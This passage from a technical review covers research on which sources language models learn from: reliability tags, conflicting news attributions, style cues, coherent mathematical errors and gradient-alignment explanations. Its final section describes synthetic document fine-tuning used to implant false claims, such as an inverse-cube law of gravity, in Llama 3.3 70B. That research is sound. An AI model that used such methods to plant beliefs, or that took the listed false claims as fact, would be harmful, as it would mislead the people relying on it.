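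When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all the data into a single stage of joint training, however, definitions with the reliable tag did better than those with the tag that had no questions to support it. All the tags were new to the model at the start of this run, so none had an advantage from novelty, and a good record seems to have helped. This is some evidence that the model learned trust as well, and that novelty or competition hid it in the two-stage version. The evidence is tentative because the single-stage version is less clean than the two-stage one.

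This problem does not affect the comparison between the reliable and unreliable tags, because both were equally familiar when Stage 2 began. It remains uncertain how a model would treat a source it has never seen. The two-stage evidence suggests that the model would not need to see a good record from such a source before learning readily from it.

### Replications on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the tag experiment on a newer language model. The direct evidence therefore comes from one research group, and the newest model the group tested was Llama-2-7B, released in 2023.

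The closest follow-up reuses the aliases to study a different property of training data, the order in which the model saw it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 aliases, divided into six successive stages. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads a question. The classifiers could tell aliases from the first and last stages apart with about 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to train them. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B and three small Qwen2.5 models. After a further 30 epochs on data from all the stages mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing.

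So these models had kept a trace of when they learned about an alias, although nothing in the alias or the question revealed it. A preference for some sources could build on a similar trace of where information came from. But the study didn't include sources that differed in reliability, and the researchers don't claim that models ordinarily use the trace. The study also shows that the alias method works with less artificial text. One version used aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and thousands of different sentence patterns, and the model still encoded the order of training.

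*Out-of-Context Abduction* tests more directly how earlier training affects later learning, and it used GPT-4o, a much more capable model. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained it in steps on replies with more and more such words, without mentioning Axolotl. GPT-4o picked up the habit more strongly after training on the descriptions than a copy that had not been trained on them. The paper interprets implicit meta-learning similarly, as a model inferring the best explanation for new data from facts it learned earlier. In this experiment, however, the content of the earlier documents changed later learning. The researchers did not vary how reliable any source seemed, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would learn more from one source than from another.

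## Which claim does a model learn when its training documents disagree?

When training documents disagree, a language model usually favours the claim that appears most often. If the claims are equally common, it tends to favour the one from the source whose other claims agree with the rest of the training data. Several research groups have found such preferences, so they have wider support than the result of the tag experiment. But finding that a model prefers one stored claim to another is weaker than finding that it learns more from new text, because the model may have learned both claims equally well.

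Conflicting claims also compete as answers to the same question, so even a slight advantage can determine which one the model gives. The new definitions in the two-stage experiment did not compete because they were about different aliases.

### Two news sources that contradict each other

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had one description attributed to "TechNews" and a different one attributed to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions with no source, which matched one report or the other. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, and called that proportion its reliability. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do. These are the averages over five fine-tuning runs:

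| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

All the evidence about TechNews involved other chatbots, so the model must have generalised from the source's record. The scores show the direction of the preference better than its strength, since a model that always gives its most likely answer could score 100% even if it favoured TechNews only slightly. At 50% reliability, the two sources had equal records, so the 60% score may be due to chance, given only 20 test chatbots, or to the name TechNews suggesting more authority on the subject.

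The test required the model only to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to behave as the more reliable source had described, their early results were inconclusive. The design also doesn't rule out that the model learned both reports equally well and repeated TechNews whenever the prompt named no source. In the training data, text with no source usually repeated TechNews, and the test questions named no source either.

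### Style and spelling as source cues

Every real document has a style, though few name their source in the first few words. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style and spelling affect which of two conflicting claims a model favours. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two incompatible sets of facts about each, covering date of birth, place of birth, university, degree subject and employer. For example, one set appeared only in newspaper style and the other only in the style of a novel. Each set appeared in five wordings, so both were equally frequent.

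After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the mixture, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of the two claims. Their preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the claim from the first style had the higher probability, so 50 means no preference. Averaged over the five facts, newspapers scored 63.9 against novels and 60.7 against social media, while correct spelling scored 59.5 against poor spelling. Dates of birth account for much of this, as the scores show when the other four facts are averaged separately:

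| Comparison | Date of birth | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers against novels | 80.1 | 59.9 |
| Newspapers against social media | 77.6 | 56.5 |
| Scientific reports against novels | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Scientific reports against social media | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Newspapers against scientific reports | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Social media against novels | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| Correct against poor spelling | 74.5 | 55.7 |

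It isn't clear why dates should be so sensitive. For the other facts, the preference is real but small.

When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, newspapers still scored 64.8 against novels, so the model was not just favouring text that resembled the statements. They also found a preference for newspapers over social media in Pythia-6.9B, with a score of 77.3, and in two Chinese models trained on Chinese versions of the biographies. The preference grew with model size within the Pythia family.

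In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting claims. It learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles than from the others and finished with higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This comes closer to showing that a model updates more on some sources, but the styles differ in more than their past reliability. A novelistic sentence surrounds a date with extra words, and a misspelling splits a familiar word into unusual tokens. Either could make the facts harder to learn, regardless of what the model had learned about novels or careless writers. Random tags avoid this problem because they differ only in their past reliability.

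Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features mark text that agrees with most other data, and use those features when claims conflict. To test this with cues the model had never seen, they began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, the data also included biographies with no source, most of which agreed with one group. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the groups' claims about the remaining people. The preference grew as the support became more uneven.

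The same thing happened when the only cue was whether the volume number of an invented publication was above or below 1,000, so the model did not need a particular word to mark the source. The preference took a good deal of training to develop, and with nine supporting biographies to one, it levelled off only at about the tenth epoch. When the newspaper's name came at the start, the model's internal representations of biographies from the same group of newspapers moved closer together, but when the name came at the end, they did not separate by group. This fits the weaker effect of tags that follow the definition.

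The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when Li and colleagues made the fine-tuning data support both styles equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels. Agreement with other data can therefore create, remove or reverse a preference during fine-tuning. It is less certain whether agreement also produced the original preference during pretraining, because they did not run a pretraining experiment.

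### When nothing marks the wrong answer

These experiments can't show whether models favour truth, because the chatbots and people are fictional. A claim about them can agree with other documents, but there is no fact for it to match. The mathematics problems that Krestnikov used do have right answers, and the correct and wrong solutions don't differ in source or format.

Each of his main datasets has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. In the random condition, the wrong solution contains a plausible slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

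The usual way to measure a preference for correct answers is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution and count how often the model finds the correct one more probable. Krestnikov shows that this pairwise accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, about the average in his data, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one a little over 4%. The correct solution then beats any single wrong one by 12 to 1, although the wrong solutions together have just as much probability. His own measure therefore adds up all the possible wrong solutions:

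share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrong_N)]

Copying frequencies gives 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. For the model with 86 million parameters, trained with random errors, the choice of measure makes a large difference:

| Measure | Score for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 87.4% |
| Share against the one wrong solution in the data | 77.6% |
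| Share against every possible wrong solution | 59.0% |

The model with 3.5 million parameters had a pairwise accuracy of 71.7% but a full share of only 18.6%. When Krestnikov trained a model of this size on similar data with no wrong answers, it still gave about a third of the probability to wrong strings that never appeared in the data, so the low share doesn't mean the small model favored errors.

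He also trained small models on errors from two false rules instead of one, assigning each problem one of the rules at random. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, while the full share stayed at about 48%. An earlier version of his paper used this rise as its main evidence that models favour the correct system, but he has since withdrawn the argument. The objection applies less to the preference scores for newspapers and novels, where each person had exactly two conflicting sets of facts.

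The correct solution had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any of the four main model sizes. Krestnikov found a similar result with ordinary prose after consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered text gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

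Frequency mattered a great deal when one version was more common. The smallest model favoured the false version in 72% of pairs when a coherent false rule appeared in 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it appeared in 80%. Frequency had less effect when the errors were random. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a share of 36%, compared with the 20% it would give by copying the training frequencies.

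### Can the model predict the error?

A model can learn to predict coherent errors, unlike random ones. To test whether this matters, Krestnikov wrote wrong answers by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which amount to add, so a final 3 always led to the same amount. In harder versions, the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers. Another version chose from a wider set of errors using a calculation that none of the models learned.

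Krestnikov scored all of these models against the same set of possible errors, about 17 or 18 for each problem, so the number of wrong answers could no longer affect the comparison. With 474 million parameters, the correct answer had these shares on new problems:

| What determines the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A calculation that no model learned | 54.8% |
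| Last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| Last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| Last digit of one number | 43.4% |

Correct answers lost their advantage once the model could learn which error to expect. The contrast between chance and a single digit held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

The 43.4% could mean that the model shifted towards the false system, or just that it was less sure of its arithmetic. A model that had mastered both the arithmetic and the selector would score 50%, because half the answers in its training data were correct. This model scored lower because it gave a good deal of probability to other wrong answers, but it still gave the correct answer about twice as much probability as the particular wrong answer that the selector picked. Krestnikov can't separate the two explanations, partly because the two datasets did not contain the same problems.

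He had expected models to favour whichever system of answers takes less information to describe. But when he varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, the share for correct answers did not rise. Predictability therefore describes his results better than simplicity does, although he tested it only on mathematics.

### What happens to the claim that loses?

A model can store a claim that it doesn't usually output. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, use the term "intra-memory conflict" for contradictory knowledge inside a model's parameters. Schuster and colleagues studied a different kind of conflict, between passages in a prompt. The DYNAMICQA dataset collects real facts that change over time or depend on a person's point of view.

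In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for where such conflicts arise. They trained four language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of them, a second biography gave a different university or employer. They also trained a copy of each model on the same data without the contradictory biographies.

They then checked, at each layer, which answer each model would give if its computation stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, the two copies' predictions became more certain at about the same rate until layer 40. After that, the predictions of the copy trained without contradictions kept becoming more certain, while the other copy's became less certain as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern, with the conflict appearing only in the last few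 layers.

Pham and colleagues could often make a model switch to the other claim by amplifying up to 30 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. This worked in 84% to 99% of cases with the invented biographies, depending on the model, and in 48% to 78% of cases with conflicts based on *DYNAMICQA*. The model's weights therefore still contained the claim it had not favored.

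The researchers found no single set of heads that settles conflicts in general. They suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each claim and that the stronger signal determines the answer, though their search was fairly coarse and left out the network's other main component. If they are right, a preference for one source could take effect only when the model answers. But their biographies did not come from sources with different track records. Running the same analysis on the newspaper and novel biographies would help show whether the signal for the disfavoured claim is weaker from the start or is overridden only in the final layers.

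A model's choice between two claims might also depend on when it learned each one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to name which of two training stages an alias came from, and it was correct about 80% of the time for aliases that were not among the examples for this task. A model could in principle use this information to favour the newer claim, but the researchers have not tested this with contradictory statements from different stages.

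### Frequency, consistency, style or truth?

The simplest explanation for a model's choice is that it learns the more common claim, and Krestnikov's coherent errors show that frequency can have a strong effect. But frequency can't explain the preference for TechNews or for newspapers, because the conflicting claims in those tests were equally common. The model must instead have used what it had learned about other claims with the same cue.

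Such learning can extend to whole groups of sources. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group truthful writers by shared features, such as a formal style. The researchers trained small models on equations from invented writers, giving each arithmetic symbol a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some writers used the true meanings for nearly every symbol, the model could extend a new writer's habits to symbols the writer had never used. When each writer was truthful about different symbols, the results varied widely. Because the researchers chose the true meanings at random, the model had learned which habits go together rather than anything about arithmetic truth.

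Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. By human ratings, its truthfulness on unrelated questions from the same collection rose from 32% to 58%. On a separate collection it rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on untruthful answers reduced truthfulness on that second collection to 31%.

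A similar idea appears in the work of Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If false statements tend to occur together, a model that notices one can better predict the next. In their simplified setting, a pair of statements is true with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. When there are very many possible random statements, knowing which kind of pair it is saves

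−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second statement. The saving is 1 bit when half the pairs are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. As evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues report that two events in the same news article are both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it seems, because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike was called off would count as false. And in their own model, "true" means only the answer that appears most often for a given subject.

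Models in these experiments thus favour claims that are common, or that appear in text with features typical of documents that agree with other documents. Style matters because it is one of these features, though fine-tuning can reverse its effect. True claims have an advantage when mistakes are scattered, because people who make mistakes independently tend to give different wrong answers, while people who are right agree. True claims lose this advantage over a false claim that many documents repeat in the same form and in formal, correctly spelled prose.

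## Why would ordinary training produce this preference?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations for implicit meta-learning, gradient alignment and selective retrieval. Under gradient alignment, a training step on a definition after Stage 1 also moves the model towards the right answers about the definition's alias, and does so more when the definition has the reliable tag than when it has the unreliable one. Under selective retrieval, the model stores both kinds of definition but retrieves mainly the reliable ones when it answers questions. Both could be true, since gradient alignment concerns why training would produce the preference and selective retrieval concerns how the weights might hold it.

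### How a step on one document affects another

Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a definition, and g_Q the gradient of the loss on a question and answer about the same alias. A training step of size η (eta) on the definition moves the parameters from θ to θ − η g_D. If the step is small, the loss on the question becomes

L_Q(θ − η g_D) ≈ L_Q(θ) − η (g_D · g_Q)

The dot product g_D · g_Q multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive if training on either document would, on balance, change the parameters in the same direction. In that case, training on the definition also lowers the loss on the question, which the model hasn't been trained on.

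Suppose that η is 0.01. The definition linking bgn to Darwin has a dot product of 2 with a question about what bgn did, and the definition linking qwe to Curie has a dot product of 0.5 with the same question about qwe. One step on a definition then lowers the loss on its question by about 0.02 for bgn and 0.005 for qwe. Stage 2 uses each definition ten times. If the dot products stayed the same and each step used one definition alone, the total reductions would be 0.2 and 0.05. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability of the correct answer would rise by about 22% for bgn and 5% for qwe.

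The definition's own loss falls by about η times the squared length of g_D, which does not depend on the question. Two definitions can therefore reach the same training loss even when only one of them substantially improves the model's later answers, as happened in the main experiment.

It also helps to split the dot product into lengths and direction:

g_D · g_Q = ‖g_D‖ × ‖g_Q‖ × (cosine of the angle between them)

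A training step on a definition can help more with a question because the gradients for the definition and the question point in more similar directions or because those gradients are longer.

### How Stage 1 could align the gradients for one tag

In Stage 1, treating xyz as Cleopatra makes both the definition of xyz and the answers about xyz more probable, so the same parameter changes can lower the loss on both. If training on the false definition of abc carried over to questions about abc in the same way, it would raise the training loss.

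The model therefore does better if updates carry over to questions only when they come from reliable definitions. The tag is the only difference between the two kinds of definition that also applies to new aliases, so whether an update carries over has to depend on the tag. When the tags return in Stage 2, the same dependence would affect what the model learns about bgn and qwe.

This explains why training might align one set of gradients and not the other, but not why it would align gradients at all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that alignment is a side effect of training in small batches, drawing on two earlier analyses.

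Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, studied what happens when a model takes several steps in a row. The second step uses a gradient computed after the first step has already moved the parameters. With g₁ and g₂ as the gradients of two batches at the starting point, the total movement, averaged over the two possible orders, is approximately

−η (g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂)

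The first term is ordinary training on both batches. The second moves the parameters in the direction that increases the dot product of the two batches' gradients. Nichol and colleagues find the same term when they expand the gradient of MAML, a method designed for meta-learning. Relative to the ordinary training term, it is four times as strong in MAML as in two plain steps. A sequence of plain steps therefore weakly optimises what MAML was designed to optimise.

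*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) makes a similar goal explicit for language models. The method uses meta-learning to make one gradient step on a text affect the model's answers as if the text were in the prompt. After a step on "Bob works at Best Buy", for example, the model should be able to answer whether Bob works at an electronics store. Implicit meta-learning would be a partial and accidental version of this, limited to text with the right cue.

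But Nichol and colleagues also give an example in which ordinary training fails to meta-learn. Each task is a sine wave with a random height and phase, and the model must reconstruct the wave from ten points. A model trained on all the waves at once can do no better than predict a flat line, because the waves average to zero. Their method, Reptile, takes many steps on one wave before moving to the next, and it finds starting parameters from which the model can quickly learn a new wave. Ordinary training shuffles its documents, so the push towards aligned gradients acts on any two batches, even if they are unrelated.

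### The penalty that small batches add

The second analysis explains why batch size might matter. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared small-batch training with an ideal descent that follows the gradient continuously. They proved that small-batch training, averaged over the possible orders of the batches, stays close to a continuous descent on a slightly different loss. When the dataset is much larger than the batch size B, that loss is approximately

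L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖² + (η/4B) Γ(θ)

Γ (gamma) measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ. It is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean gradient, and it also equals half the average squared distance between two examples' gradients. For any two examples,

‖g_i − g_j‖² = ‖g_i‖² + ‖g_j‖² − 2 (g_i · g_j)

When the lengths of the gradients are fixed, Γ can fall only if the dot products rise, so the penalty favours aligned gradients. The effect is stronger in small batches because Γ is divided by B.

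The argument is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The model can also reduce Γ by making the gradients shorter, with no change in their directions. And the middle term of the modified loss works against alignment, because gradients that point the same way add up to a longer mean. Take two gradients of length 1 at right angles. Their mean has a squared length of 0.5, and Γ is 0.5. If they turn to point the same way, the squared length of the mean rises to 1 and Γ falls to 0. With batches of one example these changes cancel exactly, and with larger batches the total penalty is higher for the aligned pair. The formula therefore implies that small batches hinder alignment less than large ones at the same step size. It doesn't imply that small-batch training produces alignment by itself. (This is compatible with the result of Nichol and colleagues. A continuous descent already includes a push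 towards larger dot products, and Smith and colleagues measured the penalty relative to that descent.)

Smith and colleagues' proof also assumes plain gradient descent and a step size so small that its product with the number of batches is small too. They call this an extreme approximation and leave adaptive optimisers for later work. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mostly used an adaptive optimiser, Adafactor, which rescales the update for each parameter. Some parameters then count for more than others in the dot product, which changes the formula for the loss on a question. Because of the step-size assumption and the different optimiser, the theory is only a rough guide to the tag experiments.

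### What the gradients looked like before Stage 2

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradients of definitions and questions for the Stage 2 aliases while the model was training on Stage 1. The model had not yet trained on any document about these people. For each alias, the researchers paired the definition's gradient with the gradient of each of its questions, using all the model's parameters, and averaged the results. Over ten seeds, they found the following:

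| Measure | Reliable tag compared with unreliable tag |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Higher |
| Dot product | Higher |
| Squared distance | About the same, or larger |
| Length of definition gradients | Larger |
| Length of question gradients | Larger |

Gradient alignment should produce the first two results. A larger squared distance would normally mean less alignment, but longer gradients can explain it. Suppose both gradients have length 2 for the reliable tag and length 1.25 for the unreliable tag, with cosines of 0.5 and 0.32. The dot products are then 2 and 0.5, as in the earlier example, but the squared distance is 4 for the reliable tag and about 2.1 for the unreliable tag.

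The loss on the questions depends on the dot product, so the squared distance doesn't refute gradient alignment. It does count against the idea that small-batch training produces the preference, because Γ is an average of squared distances and a penalty on Γ should make them smaller. All three measures did favour the reliable tag for the Stage 1 aliases, but the questions about those aliases contradicted the unreliable definitions.

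The longer question gradients are hard to explain under any hypothesis. The questions contain no tags, all the aliases are new, and the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so before Stage 2 the model should have no basis for treating questions about bgn and qwe differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say only that the lengths "appear larger", so the difference may be due to chance, which may also have affected the other measures.

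A more basic limitation is that the measurements nearly restate the main result. If training on a definition lowers the loss on related questions, the dot product must be positive, at least for small steps, and if the loss falls more for one tag, the dot product must be larger for that tag. The measurements are still useful because they show that the difference exists before Stage 2, so Stage 1 must have created it. But selective retrieval would produce the same difference. If the model had learned to answer questions by looking up reliable definitions, a step that stored another reliable definition would improve the answers about it, and the two gradients would align.

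### Larger batches weaken the effect

If the penalty on Γ causes the preference, the preference should weaken as batches grow. At a fixed step size, increasing the batch size from 256 to 16,000 documents divides the penalty by more than 60. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the batch size while training Pythia-2.8B to convergence on all the data in a single stage. The gap between the tags shrank with larger batches and nearly vanished at 16,000 documents, which is almost the whole dataset.

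However, accuracy fell for every group of aliases as batches grew, including those with no definitions. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a model that has learned less overall will usually show a smaller gap. Suppose a model internalises 60% of reliable definitions and 40% of unreliable ones, and worse training cuts these rates to 15% and 10%. The gap falls from 20 points to 5, although the model still internalises reliable definitions 1.5 times as often as unreliable ones.

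A second run with Pythia-1B and five seeds showed the same general trend, but the effect may have started to weaken again at the smallest batch size, 32. The gap should have been largest there, because that is where the penalty on Γ is strongest. With so few seeds, this is only a reason for doubt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that gradient alignment is part of the mechanism but that it's unclear whether small-batch training causes the alignment, which seems right.

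### Looking up only the reliable definitions

Selective retrieval assumes that a language model stores facts in its weights and looks them up when it needs them. In Stage 1, the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways, if only because the tags are different strings. It also learns to look up definitions when it answers questions. Looking up a definition lowers the training loss only if the definition is reliable, so the model learns to look up reliable definitions more. In Stage 2, it stores each new definition in the same way as the old definitions with the same tag, so the habit of looking up reliable definitions extends to bgn but not to qwe.

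In the simplest version, the model would recover an alias's tag while answering a question and use the tag to determine whether to rely on the definition. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activations. The activations came from a model that had completed Stage 1, as it read questions about aliases. One probe was trained to predict whether the training data contained a definition of the alias, and another to predict which tag the definition had. They tested the probes on aliases that were not used to train the probes.

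Both probes failed with the standard word order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second. The reversal curse probably explains the difference. A definition that starts with the alias trains the model to produce the tag after the alias, so the alias in a question can bring back some trace of the tag. With the standard order, the tag comes first, so the model never has to predict it from the alias.

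Implicit meta-learning occurred with both word orders, for direct and ordinary questions, so it doesn't require a tag that a linear probe can read. The probe's success with one word order also doesn't show that the model uses the tag, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its answers.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model could encode the tag in a form that a linear classifier misses. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues later used the same kind of probe on similar aliases to study training order, and they could tell when a model had learned about each one. The probes worked best at the end of the alias and just before the answer. That study used a different model and more aliases for each comparison, but it shows that linear probes can recover at least some facts about an alias's history.

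The researchers then propose a refined version in which the model looks in the places where it stores reliable definitions, without ever working out the tag. If an alias has a reliable definition, the model finds the name there, and otherwise it finds something random. They consider this plausible but are puzzled that the model wouldn't register that it had found something random, since the probe could not tell whether a definition existed.

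The refined version also has difficulty explaining the results for the never-seen tag. The model had never stored a definition with that tag, so it had no practice looking in the corresponding place. This suggests that it should have used these definitions poorly, but on direct questions it used them better than definitions with the reliable tag. The model might store unfamiliar definitions in the same place as reliable ones, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why it would. Gradient alignment doesn't explain the better performance either, and the researchers do not report gradients for the never-seen tag.

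### How models look up facts they have just learned

Other research supports the general picture of storage and lookup, though none of it tests source cues. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7B on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested whether it knew that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They looked for network components that stored the new fact as changed weights, components that sent the right query to them, and components that turned "Tokyo" into "Japanese". For this type of fact, storage was mostly in the early and middle layers, at the position of the name, and the step from "Tokyo" to "Japanese" took place in late layers.

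Ordinary questions about bgn require the same kind of inference. Feng and colleagues found that the model also stored facts in its late layers, where they did not support inferences like the one about Japanese. This suggests how two definitions could reach the same training loss with different results. The model might store reliable definitions mainly where later layers can build on them, and unreliable ones mainly where they only help reproduce the sentence. Ordinary questions would then show a gap between the two. It's less obvious that direct questions would show a larger gap, because they require only the name.

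Feng and colleagues hypothesized that a model acquires this machinery when it trains on an implication of a fact it already knows. As they predicted, a model that saw all the implications before any of the facts did not learn to draw the inference. In Stage 1, the model often sees a question after the relevant definition, because it trains on both together for 20 epochs. These questions train extraction only when the definition agrees with the answer, which happens only with the reliable tag.

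Such practice may also extend to facts that have no questions of their own. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a simplified network, fine-tuning on questions about some stored facts can make others accessible, provided the questions cover enough of the ways in which the network stored those facts. With too little coverage, the facts stay in the weights but the network can't produce them when asked. Definitions with the unreliable tag could likewise be stored but inaccessible. However, the theorem applies to a network that stores all its facts before it practises on questions, and Stage 2 definitions arrive afterwards.

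*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber et al., 2025) fine-tuned four models, including the Pythia-2.8B used in the tag experiments, on facts about invented films. It then ran each original model with fine-tuned weights at only some positions in the sentence. Using these weights at the actor's name and the last word before the answer restored nearly all of the performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. At the actor's name, the model could add information about the film role to its representation of the actor, and at the last word it could recall the missing name.

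For recall at the last word, Nief and colleagues partly separated general skill from specific facts. They combined attention weights from a model that had practised the task on other facts with late-layer weights from a model that had learned the facts in question. This recovered a good part of the performance. Selective retrieval requires this kind of division, with a reusable lookup from Stage 1 and new facts from Stage 2. But recall at the last word was much weaker in Pythia than in the newer Llama and Gemma models. In Pythia, more of the retrieval probably happens while the model processes the alias.

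A result about codenames makes selective retrieval seem less necessary. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learns to identify the city or mathematical function behind a codename. They found that fine-tuning could be replaced by a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the activations whenever the codename appears. They attribute this to the vector moving the codename towards a concept the model already has, which existing circuits can then use. If definitions work in a similar way, the model needs no special lookup for new aliases, and the tag could simply determine how strongly a training step ties bgn to the existing concept of Darwin. Repeated runs produced quite different vectors that had the same effect, so there may also be no single place where a model stores such a link. The comparison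 is limited because the model in these experiments learned one codename at a time from many examples, while in Stage 2 it learns hundreds of aliases from one short definition each.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The role of small batches is the easiest part to test. Smith and colleagues added their penalty to the loss of an image network trained with a very small step size, and its test accuracy improved. One could rerun the tag experiment with very large batches and add the penalty that small batches would have supplied. If the gap between the tags returned, the penalty would be a likely cause. Computing the penalty's gradient meant that training the image network took about five to ten times as much compute, which should be manageable for a small model.

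A complementary test would remove the penalty while keeping the batches small. Smith and colleagues did this by splitting each step into several smaller steps on the same batch. With 16 of these per batch, the image network's best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. If the penalty causes the gap in the tag experiment, the same change should shrink that gap, although it might also lower overall accuracy. Researchers could also check whether training with Adafactor produces such a penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating hidden penalties from the difference between a model's updates and those its loss alone would produce. In a small test, the method recovered a known penalty related to step size. It was less successful with dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during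 training, because the simple penalty they tried explained little of the effect.

Changing the order of documents in Stage 1 would test selective retrieval. One model could train on all the definitions and then all the questions, and another on the same documents in the opposite order. If Feng and colleagues are right about how models learn to extract facts, only the first model should learn to look up reliable definitions and show a gap in Stage 2. Gradient alignment gives no clear reason to expect this difference, because the dot product of two gradients is the same whichever document comes first. The first model might forget some definitions before it reached the questions, which would need checking.

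The preference could arise when the model learns a definition in Stage 2 or when it later looks that definition up. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on Stage 1, with the roles of the tags swapped in the second copy. Researchers would then train only the first copy on the Stage 2 definitions and add the resulting weight changes to the second. If the preference arises during learning, the second copy should still do better on bgn, because the first copy learned more about bgn. If it arises during lookup, the second copy should do better on qwe, the tag it learned to rely on. Feng and colleagues used similar weight arithmetic to transfer a newly learned ability to draw inferences. But changes computed for one copy might not work in another, so the experiment would also need a third copy, trained separately with the original tag roles, to show that the gap survives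 the transfer.

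## Do large models absorb more from credible-looking documents?

In the main test on realistic text, a large model absorbed about as much from documents that cited famous institutions as from documents that cited none. *Believe It or Not* ran this test, with implicit meta-learning in mind, to find out what makes a model believe a false claim. It used a model 25 times the size of Pythia-2.8B and documents that resemble news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The consistency and directness of the documents mattered much more than the people and institutions named in them.

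### Training a model on a false claim

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). For each false claim, they started from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, and critiqued and revised each one.

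For the main experiments, this produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on a mix of these and 40,000 ordinary web documents. Including the web documents and putting a fixed marker in front of each synthetic document made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

They did this for 24 false claims, usually with one claim per copy of the model. The claims fall into four groups:

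| Group | Example of a false claim | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with it |
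| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The task is therefore harder than Stage 2 of the tag experiment, where the model had never encountered bgn. Here, most of the claims have to replace something the model learned in pretraining.

### Three signs of belief

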